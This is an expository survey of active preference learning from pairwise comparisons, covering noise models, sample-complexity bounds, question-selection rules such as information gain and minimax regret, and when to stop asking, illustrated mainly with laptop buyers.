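In a simpler version of the procedure, the system offers one laptop that scores 0.5 on all five features and another that scores 1 for speed and 0 for everything else. The first has a utility of 0.5 whatever the weights are, and the second has a utility equal to the weight for speed. If the buyer picks the balanced laptop, the weight for speed is below 0.5, and the system next offers a balanced laptop that scores 0.25. Eight questions each for speed, battery life, screen and lightness, again 32 in total, determine those four weights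 closely enough to get the fifth by subtraction.

Nobody sells a laptop with no battery life, so a buyer may struggle to answer a question about one. The system can make the laptops more realistic by shrinking all the differences between them in proportion, which leaves the tipping point unchanged. This does no harm if the buyer's answers are error-free, but it brings the laptops' utilities closer together, and people make more mistakes when options are nearly equal.

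### Noisy logs

Mistakes in people's answers can make even prediction difficult, because the aim is to predict which option a person actually prefers, not which one they will pick on a given occasion. Ge and colleagues prove that no passive learner can do this efficiently for every source of pairs. Their proof uses a source that keeps supplying the same near-tie. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two laptops differ in utility by 0.01, the buyer picks the better one 50.25% of the time, and it takes about 108,000 answers to be 95% sure that the majority favours the right one. Predicting that pair wrongly would make almost no difference to the buyer, so this result matters more for the theory than for a shop. Ge and colleagues also show that prediction is efficient if the pairs are spread out enough that near-ties are rare.

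Recovering the weights, on the other hand, can become possible because of noise. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of maximum likelihood for a linear utility under the Bradley–Terry model. Leaving out a small regularisation term, the bound says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

average of [(ŵ − w)·(x(a) − x(b))]² ≤ C × (m + log(1/δ)) / n

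where ŵ is the estimate, w is the true list of weights, n is the number of comparisons, C is a constant, and the average runs over the pairs (a, b) in the log. The left-hand side is the average squared error in the predicted utility gaps, so this guarantees good predictions for pairs like the recorded ones. Ge and colleagues extend the bound to some other forms of noise.

To get from there to the weights, we divide by λ, the average squared difference between the paired options in the direction in which they vary least. (λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the differences.) The number of comparisons that guarantees a distance of at most ε therefore grows in proportion to m/(λε²).

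Suppose the paired laptops typically differ by 0.4 on each feature, independently of the others. Then λ is 0.16. If faster laptops nearly always have better batteries too, the typical difference in the direction "more speed, less battery life" might be only 0.04. That makes λ 0.0016, and the shop needs 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. If the two features always differ by the same amount, λ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee about how she trades one for the other.

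The constant C in Zhu and colleagues' formula grows rapidly with the largest utility the model allows, because a buyer who almost always chooses the option she prefers reveals little about how strongly she prefers it. Raising the largest allowed utility from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons needed for the guarantee by about 870.

Poor coverage can also lead to a bad final choice. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four options in which picking the one with the highest estimated utility loses at least 0.1 in expected utility, however long the log is. An option that the log covers poorly can get a high estimate by chance. They instead judge each option by the lowest utility that is plausible given the data, which makes the loss shrink as the log grows.

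### The best fixed design

Choosing the pairs carefully in advance can prevent poor coverage, but the estimates still improve slowly as comparisons are added. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, study models that give each of d items its own utility. They prove that for any set of pairs fixed in advance, no method can guarantee that the average squared error falls faster than d²/n, where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many comparisons. The rate is the same if people give noisy numerical scores instead, so the limit comes from the noise, not the format of the answers.

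The choice of pairs still affects the error. With 15 options, a designer could spread the comparisons evenly over all 105 pairs or repeat 14 pairs that link the options in a chain. If the utilities are close together, the chain gives 5.3 times the squared error of the even spread for the same number of answers, because errors accumulate along the chain. Using 14 pairs that all include one central option reduces this to 1.9 times.

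### Information from mistakes

Noisy answers can distinguish weights that error-free answers cannot, as in the earlier choice between a laptop and a desktop. This holds even when one machine is better on every feature. Suppose one laptop scores 0.9 points more than another for speed and 0.1 points more on each of the other four features. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a buyer whose weight for speed is 0.3 picks the first laptop 58% of the time, and one whose weight is 0.1 picks it 54% of the time. But telling these two buyers apart reliably takes about 1,700 answers.

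Ge and colleagues explain that the extra information comes from the strong assumption about the noise, and it is unreliable if that assumption is wrong. If the buyer were twice as erratic as the model assumes, 58% would indicate a utility gap twice as large. Her weight for speed would then be about 0.7, but the shop would estimate it at 0.3. If the shop knew nothing about the form of the noise, the pair would not help it find her weights.

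### How noise shrinks the advantage of asking

Noise makes a single answer unreliable, so Ge and colleagues' version of the active algorithm asks every halving question T times and follows the majority. If the vote is too close, the true weights are probably near the cut, so the algorithm moves on to the next direction.

The proof sets T, the number of times each question is repeated, in proportion to 1/(F(ε/√(m − 1)) − ½)², where F is the logistic curve, m is the number of features and ε is the target distance. For small x, F(x) − ½ is about x/4, so T grows in proportion to m/ε². For five features and a target distance of 0.1, the formula gives about 147,000 repetitions of each of the 16 questions, or about 2.4 million answers in total.

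Ge and colleagues' theorem doesn't support their conclusion that their active bound is much better than the passive one. The total stated in the theorem omits the number of different questions, which their proof includes. When they apply the theorem to the Bradley–Terry model, they replace 1/(F(ε/√(m − 1)) − ½)² with an exponential that is never greater than 1, which would mean that greater accuracy requires almost no extra comparisons. They also compare an active bound on the distance with a passive bound on the squared distance.

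Measured in the same way, both bounds grow with 1/ε². Ignoring logarithmic factors, the active bound also grows roughly with m², while the passive bound grows with m if the recorded comparisons are varied. Because these are upper bounds, they don't show that asking questions is worse than using recorded comparisons, but they do show that repeating each question until the majority is clear is wasteful. An active learner is still guaranteed to be able to recover the weights from a polynomial number of noisy answers, even when no suitable record exists.

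The advantage of asking depends on the noise, as we can see with the buyer who trades speed for battery life. Suppose her true weight is 0.5 and we multiply all her utilities by a constant. A larger constant makes her more consistent. The table gives the approximate number of answers needed for a 95% confidence interval of width 0.01. The ideal questions all have their tipping point exactly at her true weight, but a real system would have to find that weight first.

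| Largest possible utility gap | Wrong answers when the tipping point is 0.1 from her weight | Ideal questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 615,000 | 627,000 |
| 10 | 27% | 6,100 | 15,600 |
| 100 | 0.005% | 61 | 1,500 |
| No errors | 0% | 7 (by halving) | 475 |

In the first row, every answer is nearly random wherever the tipping point is, so choosing the questions saves only 2%. Ge and colleagues' setting has this noise level: utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a buyer would choose the worst conceivable laptop over the best one 27% of the time. In the third row, most random questions have obvious answers, and choosing good questions saves about 96%. A designer therefore needs to know how consistent people are before deciding whether adaptive questions are worthwhile.

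Better algorithms can't remove the need for more answers when utility gaps are small. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) presents a method for correctly ordering every pair in a given pool under Bradley–Terry noise. The method concentrates on pairs whose order is still in doubt, and the paper proves that the main term in the number of answers it needs is within a constant factor of the best possible if utility gaps are bounded. But that number can still grow with the inverse square of the smallest utility gap in the pool, so a gap one-tenth the size may require 100 times as many answers.

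### Pools without useful questions

Even if every answer is error-free, choosing questions from an existing pool may not reduce the number needed, as Wang and Dughmi's example of points along a curve showed.

Dasgupta's version uses points on a circle, and it translates directly into comparisons. Suppose laptops differ in screen size, keyboard stiffness and price, and people's tastes in the first two vary. In every pair in the pool, the first laptop is cheaper by the same amount, and the differences in screen and keyboard point in all directions equally often. One possible buyer always chooses the cheaper laptop. Each of 100 others does the same except in her own 1% slice of directions, where she likes the more expensive laptop's screen and keyboard enough to pay the difference.

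Each question rules out only one of these 100 buyers unless it asks about the right slice, so a 50% chance of finding the slice takes about 50 questions. In general, the number of questions grows with 1/ε. Choosing a simple model doesn't help, because a linear utility fits each buyer's preferences.

Other buyers' preferences are much easier to learn. If a buyer chooses the more expensive machine in 20% of pairs, it takes about five random questions to find such a pair. Binary search then locates each edge of her slice to within 1% in about seven questions. If the differences between machines are spread evenly over all directions in the three features, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε for every buyer.

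A few pairs with equal prices would also solve the problem. Each of the 100 buyers with a slice prefers the first machine in half of those pairs and the second in the other half, so binary search quickly finds the direction in screen size and keyboard stiffness that a given buyer likes best, which locates her slice. But if only one pair in a million has equal prices, the pool must contain about a million pairs before this works. A system that constructs its own questions can set the prices equal, which is why Dasgupta's result doesn't conflict with the halving procedure of Ge and colleagues.

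*The true sample complexity of active learning* argues that such lower bounds can mislead, since active learning often helps a great deal in the long run even where they apply. Finding a 1% slice may take about 100 questions, but after that each tenfold improvement in accuracy takes only about seven more. But if the buyer always chooses the cheaper machine, a system that guesses this from the start is right immediately and needs the remaining questions only to confirm it.

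In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found little benefit from actively selecting pairs when training language models. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons between the models' own responses, with other AI models as judges. Their active method selected the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs with the largest difference in the model's implied scores. Compared with random selection, this method did not consistently increase how often the judges preferred the trained model to the original, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

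Active selection did make training more stable for one small model, Gemma-2B. With two of the judges, random selection reduced its average accuracy on standard benchmarks by 10 and 12 percentage points, mainly because some runs collapsed, while active selection kept it within half a point of the original. Oh and colleagues suggest that the models' own responses are already varied enough for random pairs to work well. However, they tested only one selection rule, which favours pairs that the model already rates as far apart. Zhao and Jun recommend nearly the opposite based on their analysis, so the experiment provides little evidence about rules that favour pairs the model rates as close.

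## Choosing the next question when answers are uncertain

Ge and colleagues' algorithm copes with mistaken answers by repeating each question until the majority is clear, then discarding half of the remaining weights. A system can learn more from the same answers if it keeps every candidate model and only changes how probable each one is. Such a system scores the questions it could ask, asks the one with the best score, updates the probabilities and starts again.

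Suppose the buyer who trades speed for battery life has a weight for speed, w, of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, with a probability of 25% each. The system asks her to choose between two laptops with a tipping point of 0.5, so she prefers the faster one if w is 0.6 or 0.8. She gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If she picks the faster laptop, Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 by 0.9 and the other two by 0.1, then rescales all four to add up to 1. That gives 45% each for 0.6 and 0.8, and 5% each for 0.2 and 0.4. If the system repeats the question and she picks the slower laptop, all four return to 25%.

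A system that deleted 0.2 and 0.4 after the first answer could not restore them if that answer turned out to be wrong. The seven halving questions that narrow w to an interval of width 0.008 are guaranteed to keep the true w in that interval only if all seven answers are right. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, that happens 48% of the time.

In practice, weights can take any value, so the system has to approximate the probabilities. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (Defresne, Mandi and Guns, 2025) uses an ensemble of 25 weight vectors. Each starts from different random values, and the system refits all of them after every answer. If the vectors give an option very different utilities, the system treats that option's utility as uncertain.

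The loop also works for trees. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, 2026) fits a tree that divides the options by thresholds and gives each final group an uncertain value. A threshold scores well if it separates winners from losers. For example, if the winner has more than eight hours of battery life and the loser has less in seven of ten comparisons, the reverse is true in one, and both options fall on the same side in two, the score is (7 − 1)/10 = 0.6. The algorithm then removes the eight comparisons that the threshold separates, much as the greedy algorithm for LP-trees does, and passes the other two down to the branches.

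Quadt and colleagues also list 21 earlier programs that search for good designs and ask a user to judge some of them during the search. Only three choose their questions by active learning. Eight ask at random, and four always ask about the current best design. Quadt and colleagues' own program was better at finding the user's favourite design than two of these 21, one of which asks random questions. But that program also uses a different kind of tree, so we can't tell from this result how much the choice of questions helped.

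### Scoring the questions

Suppose the system can ask the speed-and-battery buyer one of three questions. Question A is the one above. Question B has a tipping point of 0.7, so only a buyer with a weight of 0.8 prefers the faster laptop. Question C has the same tipping point as A, but the two laptops are so alike that she answers correctly only 60% of the time.

| Question | Split of the four weights | Wrong answers | Chance of the likelier answer | Expected information gain |
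|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2–2 | 10% | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| B | 3–1 | 10% | 70% | 0.41 bits |
| C | 2–2 | 40% | 50% | 0.03 bits |

The simplest rule is to ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict. A and C tie for first because their answers are 50–50, and B comes last. Another rule is to ask the question that rules out the most of the version space, the set of models still consistent with the answers. If we take her answers at face value, A and C each rule out two of the four weights, while B rules out one or three, which averages 1.5. A and C therefore tie under this rule too.

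Expected information gain measures how much an answer should reduce the system's uncertainty about the weights:

gain = h(p) − average of h(pₘ), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the overall chance that she picks the first laptop, and pₘ is the chance if m is her true weight. The first term is the uncertainty about her answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the system knew her weight, which comes entirely from her mistakes. The gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for A, 0.88 − 0.47 = 0.41 bits for B, and 1 − 0.97 = 0.03 bits for C.

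Both answers to C are equally likely, but C is by far the worst of the three questions. The system can't predict her answer mainly because she can't answer reliably, so her answer gives little information about her preferences. The majority of about 40 answers to questions like C would be as reliable as a single answer to A.

If every question had the same error rate, all three rules would select A. They select different questions only when some questions are harder to answer than others, which is normal under the Bradley–Terry model because mistakes depend on the utility gap. A system can easily create a question like C by accident if it shrinks the differences between two laptops to make the laptops more realistic.

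The same calculation works for any finite set of models. Identifying one of the 1,536 LP-trees on three attributes takes 10.6 bits, or 11 questions if every answer is right. If 10% of answers are wrong, each question yields at most 0.53 bits, so a system needs about 20 questions to be nearly certain, even if it chooses them perfectly. If 40% of answers are wrong, it needs about 364.

### Cutting a region of weights

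If answers contain no errors, a system does not need probabilities and can keep only the region of weights that fit every answer. Each answer cuts off part of the region along a flat boundary. Marketing researchers use this approach, called the polyhedral method, in customer surveys. The standard version cuts through a central point of the region, roughly across its longest direction, so each answer removes about half.

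Halving the region each time doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. Suppose two unknown weights lie in a square with sides of length 1, and ten cuts all run parallel to the same side. The remaining region has 1/1,024 of the original area, but it is a strip of length 1, so one of the weights could still be anywhere in its original range.

*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026) prevents this by choosing the cuts before the questions. In each round, the method finds the smallest ball containing the region and plans perpendicular cuts through the ball's centre, one for each free weight. It then solves a system of linear equations to find pairs of products whose comparisons produce those cuts.

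The region's diameter provably shrinks by at least a fixed proportion in every round. With three features whose weights add up to 1, two weights are free, so the ball is a circle. Two perpendicular cuts leave at most a quarter of it, which fits into a circle with 71% of the original radius. Two rounds, or four questions, are therefore enough to halve the radius. With five features, a round takes four questions and guarantees only that the radius shrinks to 87%, so halving it can take 20 questions.

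For linear utilities, Wei and colleagues compared their method with the standard polyhedral method and found that the two converge about equally fast. Since both choose their questions actively, the comparison doesn't show whether either needs fewer questions than random selection. The new method adds the guarantee, but this depends on error-free answers because one mistake can permanently remove the true weights from the region.

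### Concentrating on good options

A shop that wants to recommend a computer doesn't need to know how a buyer would rank the bad ones. Upper-confidence rules therefore favour options that are probably good as well as options that are uncertain. Defresne and colleagues score each option by

(1 − γ) × average utility + γ × spread

where the average and the spread are taken over the 25 weight vectors. They set γ to 1/t for question t, so the emphasis moves from uncertain options to good ones as the session goes on.

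Suppose the four possible values of w are still equally likely. One laptop scores 0.9 for speed and 0.1 for battery life, so its utility averages 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Another scores 0.6 on both, so its utility is 0.60 whatever w is. At the second question, γ is 0.5 and the fast laptop wins by 0.34 to 0.30. At the tenth, γ is 0.1 and the balanced laptop wins by 0.54 to 0.47.

Defresne and colleagues tested the two parts of the score separately on a computer configuration task with 20 simulated users. They counted the questions needed to bring average regret (the share of the best possible utility that the recommendation loses) below 10%. The full rule took 50 questions, average utility alone took 55, and spread alone took 78. Spread alone did worst because it selects questions about computers that nobody would choose.

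Because the rule scores options one at a time, the two best-scoring options are often nearly the same. Defresne and colleagues avoid this by sorting the options into clusters and taking the best-scoring option from each of two randomly chosen clusters. Without this step, 98.3% of the pairs in a route-planning task came from a single cluster. Simulated users had no preference in 8.0% of those questions, compared with 0.7% with clustering, and the final regret was 13.5% instead of 0.5%.

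They compared their method only with other active methods, so their results don't measure how many fewer questions it needs than random selection either. On the routing task with ten stops, Choice Perceptron, an older active method, needed 66 questions to reach 10% regret. Changing only the way it selects questions reduced this to 29, changing only the fitting method to maximum likelihood reduced it to 25, and changing both reduced it to 20. Better fitting therefore saved at least as many questions as better selection.

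On the configuration task, the two changes together reduced the number of questions from 51 to 50. When both selection rules used maximum likelihood, the older rule was faster, at 47 questions. But after 100 questions, the new rule gave much better recommendations, with 2.2% regret compared with 8.6%.

### Information about a decision

Expected information gain also depends on what the system is trying to estimate. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026) try to determine which of two drugs is better for each patient with Parkinson's disease. The drugs affect 13 outcomes, including tremor, sleep and cognition, which a clinician has to weigh against each other. For each patient, the target is the probability that a clinician would prefer the outcome under one drug to the outcome under the other.

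They give an example of a question whose answer is very uncertain but doesn't help with the treatment decision. Suppose a drug always improves mobility, but improves pain in half of cases and worsens it by the same amount in the other half. The clinician's weight for pain then cancels out of the average treatment effect. The system would learn something about the clinician from a question about pain relief alone, so a rule that scores questions by how much information they provide about the whole utility would give it a positive score. But the answer would have no bearing on whether to prescribe the drug.

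In their experiment, a simulated clinician compared pairs of real patient profiles. Every method started with the same 20 random questions, and the researchers ran each method 15 times. The table shows the average squared error in the target probabilities, multiplied by 1,000, for drugs whose effects differ mildly.

| How the system chooses questions | 40 questions | 80 | 120 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
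| At random | 12.4 | 10.6 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Information about the whole utility | 13.2 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Information about individual comparisons of the drugs' outcomes | 11.7 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Information about the treatment effect | 6.3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Choosing questions to target the treatment effect gave about the same error after 40 questions as random selection did after 120. The reduction in questions was similar when the drugs' effects differed strongly. In both cases, choosing questions to learn about the whole utility was no better than random selection at 40 questions, but clearly better by 120.

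When the drugs had almost identical effects, targeting did no better than the other two active rules. All three still had a lower error after 80 questions than random selection had after 150.

The active rules predicted the clinician's answers to new questions about equally well. With mild effects, their accuracies were within about one percentage point of each other from 80 questions on, but their errors on the treatment effect differed by a factor of up to about five.

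These savings are probably close to a best case, because the simulated clinician made mistakes of exactly the form the fitted model assumed. Giordani and colleagues also modelled a single average clinician, whereas real clinicians disagree with one another.

### Sampling uncertain pairs more often

A system can choose its next question at random, with better odds for some questions, instead of always asking the top-scoring one. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) uses this method to find out which language model gives the best answers to each type of prompt. It draws each pair of models with a probability proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that the first model wins. A pair with even odds has a weight of 0.25 and a pair with a 90% favourite has a weight of 0.09, so the even pair is drawn 2.8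 times as often.

This rule is a softer version of asking the least predictable question, and it has a similar weakness. If the system has compared two models 1,000 times and found them equal, it gives that pair the same weight as a pair it has never compared but guesses to be equal. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the rule ignores how many times each pair has been compared, and suggest correcting this in future work.

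The rule was tested by replaying recorded judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories answered by six language models, it agreed with nearly 80% of the judgments after 100 comparisons. Uniform sampling, which draws every pair equally often, was barely better than guessing. It didn't catch up within those 100 comparisons, so we can't say how many comparisons the rule saved.

That gap is surprisingly large. The six models differ a great deal in quality, so 100 random comparisons should be enough to tell some of the strong ones from the weak ones. It is also hard to see how moderately different odds could raise agreement from near chance to 80%. The method also did substantially better than uniform sampling on a second set of about 33,000 judgments, but I'd want to see the MT-Bench result repeated before relying on its size.

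The rule saved no comparisons on a third data set. Roy and colleagues took 3,325 comparisons among five leading models from LMArena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers. After 300 comparisons, both methods still performed close to chance. When all the models are about equally good, every pair has nearly the same weight, so the rule samples pairs almost uniformly.

Choosing questions actively can also make results worse. In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, Roy and colleagues found that three older rules, which favour informative or promising pairs, sometimes did worse than uniform sampling when the prompts fell into a fixed set of types. They attribute this to a mismatch of goals, since such rules were often designed to make good choices during the questioning rather than to give the best recommendation at the end.

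### Constructing pairs or choosing them from a pool

All these rules need candidate questions to score. A system that constructs its own pairs can put the tipping point exactly where an answer would be most useful, but a pool, like a log, may not contain a pair with a tipping point near there.

Info-Synth, the method of Nadagouda and colleagues, constructs pairs for a model in which the user's ideal item is a point in a feature space and the user prefers items closer to it. It places the two items on opposite sides of the current estimate of that point, along the direction in which the estimate is most uncertain, which makes both answers equally likely. It also has to set the distance between the items to avoid a question like C.

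For this it uses a model of the user's confidence. If the squared distances from the ideal point to items a and b are dₐ and d_b, then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = (d_b − dₐ) / (σ√(dₐ² + d_b²))

and σ sets the amount of noise. With σ = 0.3, squared distances of 1 and 2 give an 82% chance of choosing the closer item. Squared distances of 100 and 101 differ by the same amount but give only 50.6%, because both items are so far from what the user wants. Items that are almost identical also give nearly 50%. The best separation is in between, and it shrinks as the system becomes more certain of the ideal point.

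Nadagouda and colleagues compared constructed pairs with random ones on synthetic data and on tuning the controller of a simulated robot. Constructed pairs gave lower errors for the same number of questions in both tests. They plotted error against the number of questions but did not report how many questions the method saved. In some of the robot tests, choosing from a pool by information gain did about as well as constructing pairs, so construction saved few or no questions there.

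The simulated users in the robot tests answered according to how well the robot followed its path, so the tests don't show whether real people's confidence falls the way the formula assumes.

Constructing a pair can take far less computation than scoring a large pool of pairs. By Nadagouda and colleagues' formulas, scoring all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 items with ten features takes about 50,000 times as many operations as constructing one pair. When they had to use real text summaries, they used a quick formula to discard most of the pool and calculated the information gain only for the rest. This was as accurate as scoring every pair and much faster, though discarding too many pairs meant asking somewhat more questions.

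The advantage reverses when every option has to satisfy complicated constraints. To construct a delivery route, for example, a system has to solve a hard optimisation problem. Defresne and colleagues measured how long a user would wait for each question:

| Task | Choice Perceptron, constructing pairs | Defresne and colleagues, pool of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer configuration | 0.54 seconds | 0.004 seconds |
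| Route with 10 stops | 0.24 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| Route with 20 stops | 52.2 seconds | 0.004 seconds |
| Route with 100 stops | Over 300 seconds | 0.050 seconds |

The system has to generate the pool first, which took up to 20 minutes for the largest routes, but it can do this before the user arrives.

Defresne and colleagues reduced the time needed to generate the pool by letting its options break some of the constraints. For computer configuration, a pool of random combinations took 0.3 seconds to generate and a pool of valid ones took 9.5 seconds. The system needed 50 questions with the random pool and 54 with the valid pool, and final regret was 2.2% and 1.9%, respectively. So impossible options did little harm, at least with simulated users. A real buyer might hesitate over a computer whose parts don't fit together, or judge it by that fault instead of by the features the question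 is about.

Whether a constructed option looks natural depends on what the user sees. In the robot test, any controller settings produce a path that an engineer can watch and judge. But an arbitrary point in the feature space of text summaries doesn't correspond to any readable text. Patient profiles are harder because a system can easily construct a combination of symptoms that no patient has. Giordani and colleagues therefore drew their questions from about 1.37 million pairs of real patients' profiles, scoring a random 2,000 pairs each time they chose a question.

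## Finding the best option and deciding when to stop

A scoring rule such as expected information gain determines which question to ask next, but not when to stop asking, which depends on how the answers will be used.

If a buyer makes no mistakes, a shop can find her favourite of 15 laptops in 14 comparisons. Without a model of her preferences, it can't guarantee this in fewer, because 14 laptops each have to lose at least once and each comparison has only one loser. A full ranking takes at least 41 comparisons by the counting bound, since log₂(15!) is about 40.3.

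| Goal | 15 options | 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best | 14 | 999 |
| Rank them all (counting bound) | 41 | 8,530 |
| Compare every pair | 105 | 499,500 |

No method can guarantee a full ranking of 15 items in 41 comparisons. Peczarski (2011), in *Towards Optimal Sorting of 16 Elements*, describes a computer search that took about 17,500 hours of processor time and showed that the minimum is 42. For 16 items the counting bound is 45, but Stober and Weiß (2022), in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*, proved that the minimum is 46.

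A log of random pairs does badly at both goals. Ailon (2012) points out in *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* that such a log reveals the full ranking only if it contains every pair of neighbours in that ranking. With 15 laptops, the log needs 101 of the 105 pairs to have at least a 50% chance of this. Finding only the best laptop is not much easier. The second-best laptop loses only to the best one, so unless the log contains that pair, both remain unbeaten. A log of half the pairs therefore has at most a 50% chance of identifying the best laptop.

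### Minimax regret

These counts treat the laptops as unrelated items. If the shop has a model of the buyer's utility, an answer about two laptops also gives information about the others, so the shop may be able to stop before 14 questions. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, base the decision to stop on how much utility she could still lose. The maximum regret of an option x is

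MR(x) = the largest value of u(y) − u(x)

over all available options y and all utility functions u that fit her answers so far. The system recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret, and that smallest value is the minimax regret.

Suppose the shop has only the two laptops from the upper-confidence example left to offer the buyer who trades speed for battery life. The fast one has a utility of 0.1 + 0.8w, where w is her weight for speed, and the balanced one has a utility of 0.6. Before the shop asks any questions, w could be anything from 0 to 1. She could lose up to 0.5 in utility by accepting the fast laptop (if w is 0), and up to 0.3 by accepting the balanced one (if w is 1). The shop therefore recommends the balanced laptop.

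Suppose it already has her answer about two older models with a tipping point of 0.5, and perhaps another about a pair with a tipping point of 0.75:

| Possible values of w | Maximum regret, fast | Maximum regret, balanced | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Balanced |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Balanced |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Fast |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Either |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0 | 0.3 | Fast |

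If w is below 0.5, the balanced laptop is better for every remaining value of w. Its maximum regret is zero, so no further question can change the recommendation. The shop still knows little about w, but it has no reason to ask seven questions to narrow its range to 0.01. If w is above 0.5, the fast laptop has a maximum regret of 0.1. The shop can stop there if it tolerates that loss, but has to continue if it wants certainty.

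With two laptops, the obvious next question is which she prefers. For large catalogues, Boutilier and colleagues suggest a similar question, asking her to compare the current recommendation with the rival responsible for its maximum regret. If she prefers the recommendation, her answer rules out the utility function that made the rival look so much better, and the minimax regret usually falls. The system repeats this until the minimax regret drops below a chosen tolerance. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* notes that it can also stop earlier if more questions would be too burdensome.

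Boutilier and colleagues simulated car rental customers whose utility depended on 150 unknown numbers. Minimax regret fell from about 18% of the best possible utility to under 2% after 80 questions, and to almost zero after 160. A rule that always halved the widest remaining range did much worse, because it asked about combinations of features that no available car had. In each question, the customer chose between a given outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, rather than between two cars. Boutilier and colleagues expected the approach to work for ordinary comparisons, but did not test this.

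A system often finds a good recommendation well before it can prove that the recommendation is good. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) deals with plans for sequences of decisions. In one experiment, the system found a nearly optimal plan in fewer than 50 questions. Proving this took more questions, and minimax regret took almost 100 to reach zero.

A system can stop sooner if it uses average regret instead of the worst case. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) weights each possible loss by its probability:

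expected regret of x against y = average of max(0, u(y) − u(x))

If every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the balanced laptop has an expected regret of 0.056 against the fast one, compared with a worst-case regret of 0.3. A shop that tolerates an expected regret of 0.1 could recommend it without asking any questions. Boutilier and colleagues object that a good average is "cold comfort" to a user who gets a bad recommendation, and that reasonable starting probabilities are often hard to find.

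But their worst-case guarantee holds only if she never makes a mistake. Suppose her true weight is 0.9 and she answers the question with the tipping point of 0.5 wrongly. The shop would calculate a maximum regret of zero for the balanced laptop, when her actual regret would be 0.22. A system that allowed for a 10% error rate would calculate an expected regret of 0.011, so it could still ask another question if its tolerance was lower.

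### Stopping when the weights are accurate enough

Sometimes the options aren't known in advance, so the algorithm has to learn the weights themselves. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare possible results of the US heart transplant system, such as survival on the waiting list and the distance hearts travel, and used the learned weights to design an allocation policy. Their algorithm stops when its estimate of the six weights, scaled to a vector of length 1, should be within 0.05 of the true vector.

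The algorithm starts like the standard polyhedral method, which tends to shrink the region of possible weights quickly but has no proven limit on the number of questions. After 30 questions, it therefore switches to a finite list of millions of candidates. It asks the person to sort a small random sample of them, uses the order to eliminate many others, and repeats. This second phase has a proven limit on the expected number of questions.

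The 26 people who finished answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8, so a fixed-length questionnaire would have been too long for some and too short for others. People who gave up did so after 8.3 questions on average. Zilberstein and colleagues excluded them, so the average of 39.8 describes only people patient enough to finish. In simulations, 250 random questions weren't enough to reach the required accuracy. The new algorithm needed about as many questions as the halving algorithm of Ge and colleagues, but had 30% less error when answers were noisy.

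### ALEC

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek designed their method, ALEC (Adaptive Lexicographic Elicitation of Comparisons), to find the best option when answers contain errors. As usual in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, its answers are ratios, such as "three times as good". For n options, it works as follows:

1. Ask n comparisons that link all the options, directly or indirectly.
2. Give each option a score so that the ratios between scores match the answers as closely as possible. (The fit is least squares on the logarithms of the ratios.)
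3. Rank the options by score, and compare the leader with the highest-ranked option that it hasn't yet met. If it has met them all, do the same for the option in second place.
4. Update the scores and the ranking after every answer, and stop when the leader is unlikely to be much worse than the best option, or after 2n additional comparisons.

The stopping rule uses an upper bound on the probability that the leader's score is more than 5% below the best. It adds up a separate probability for each rival j:

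bound = Σ F(−(gap to j + 0.051) / (s√R))

The gap is the difference between the logarithms of the two scores, 0.051 is −ln(0.95), s is the estimated size of the person's errors, and F is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t distribution. R measures how indirectly the answers link the leader to the rival. If the only link is a chain of three comparisons, R is 3. Comparing the two directly cuts R to 0.75, and no other single question would reduce it as much. The recommended setting is to stop when the bound is 10% or less.

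Calvo Pascual and Mazurek illustrate the method with published judgments about the consumption of seven drinks. The first six comparisons put water ahead, with twice the score of coffee and soda, four times that of tea, beer and milk, and 12 times that of wine. In this example they omit the 5% allowance, and their bound on the chance that water isn't the true leader starts at 35%. Coffee and milk each contribute about 7 percentage points. Milk contributes as much as coffee despite having half its score, because four comparisons separate milk from water, while coffee was compared with water directly.

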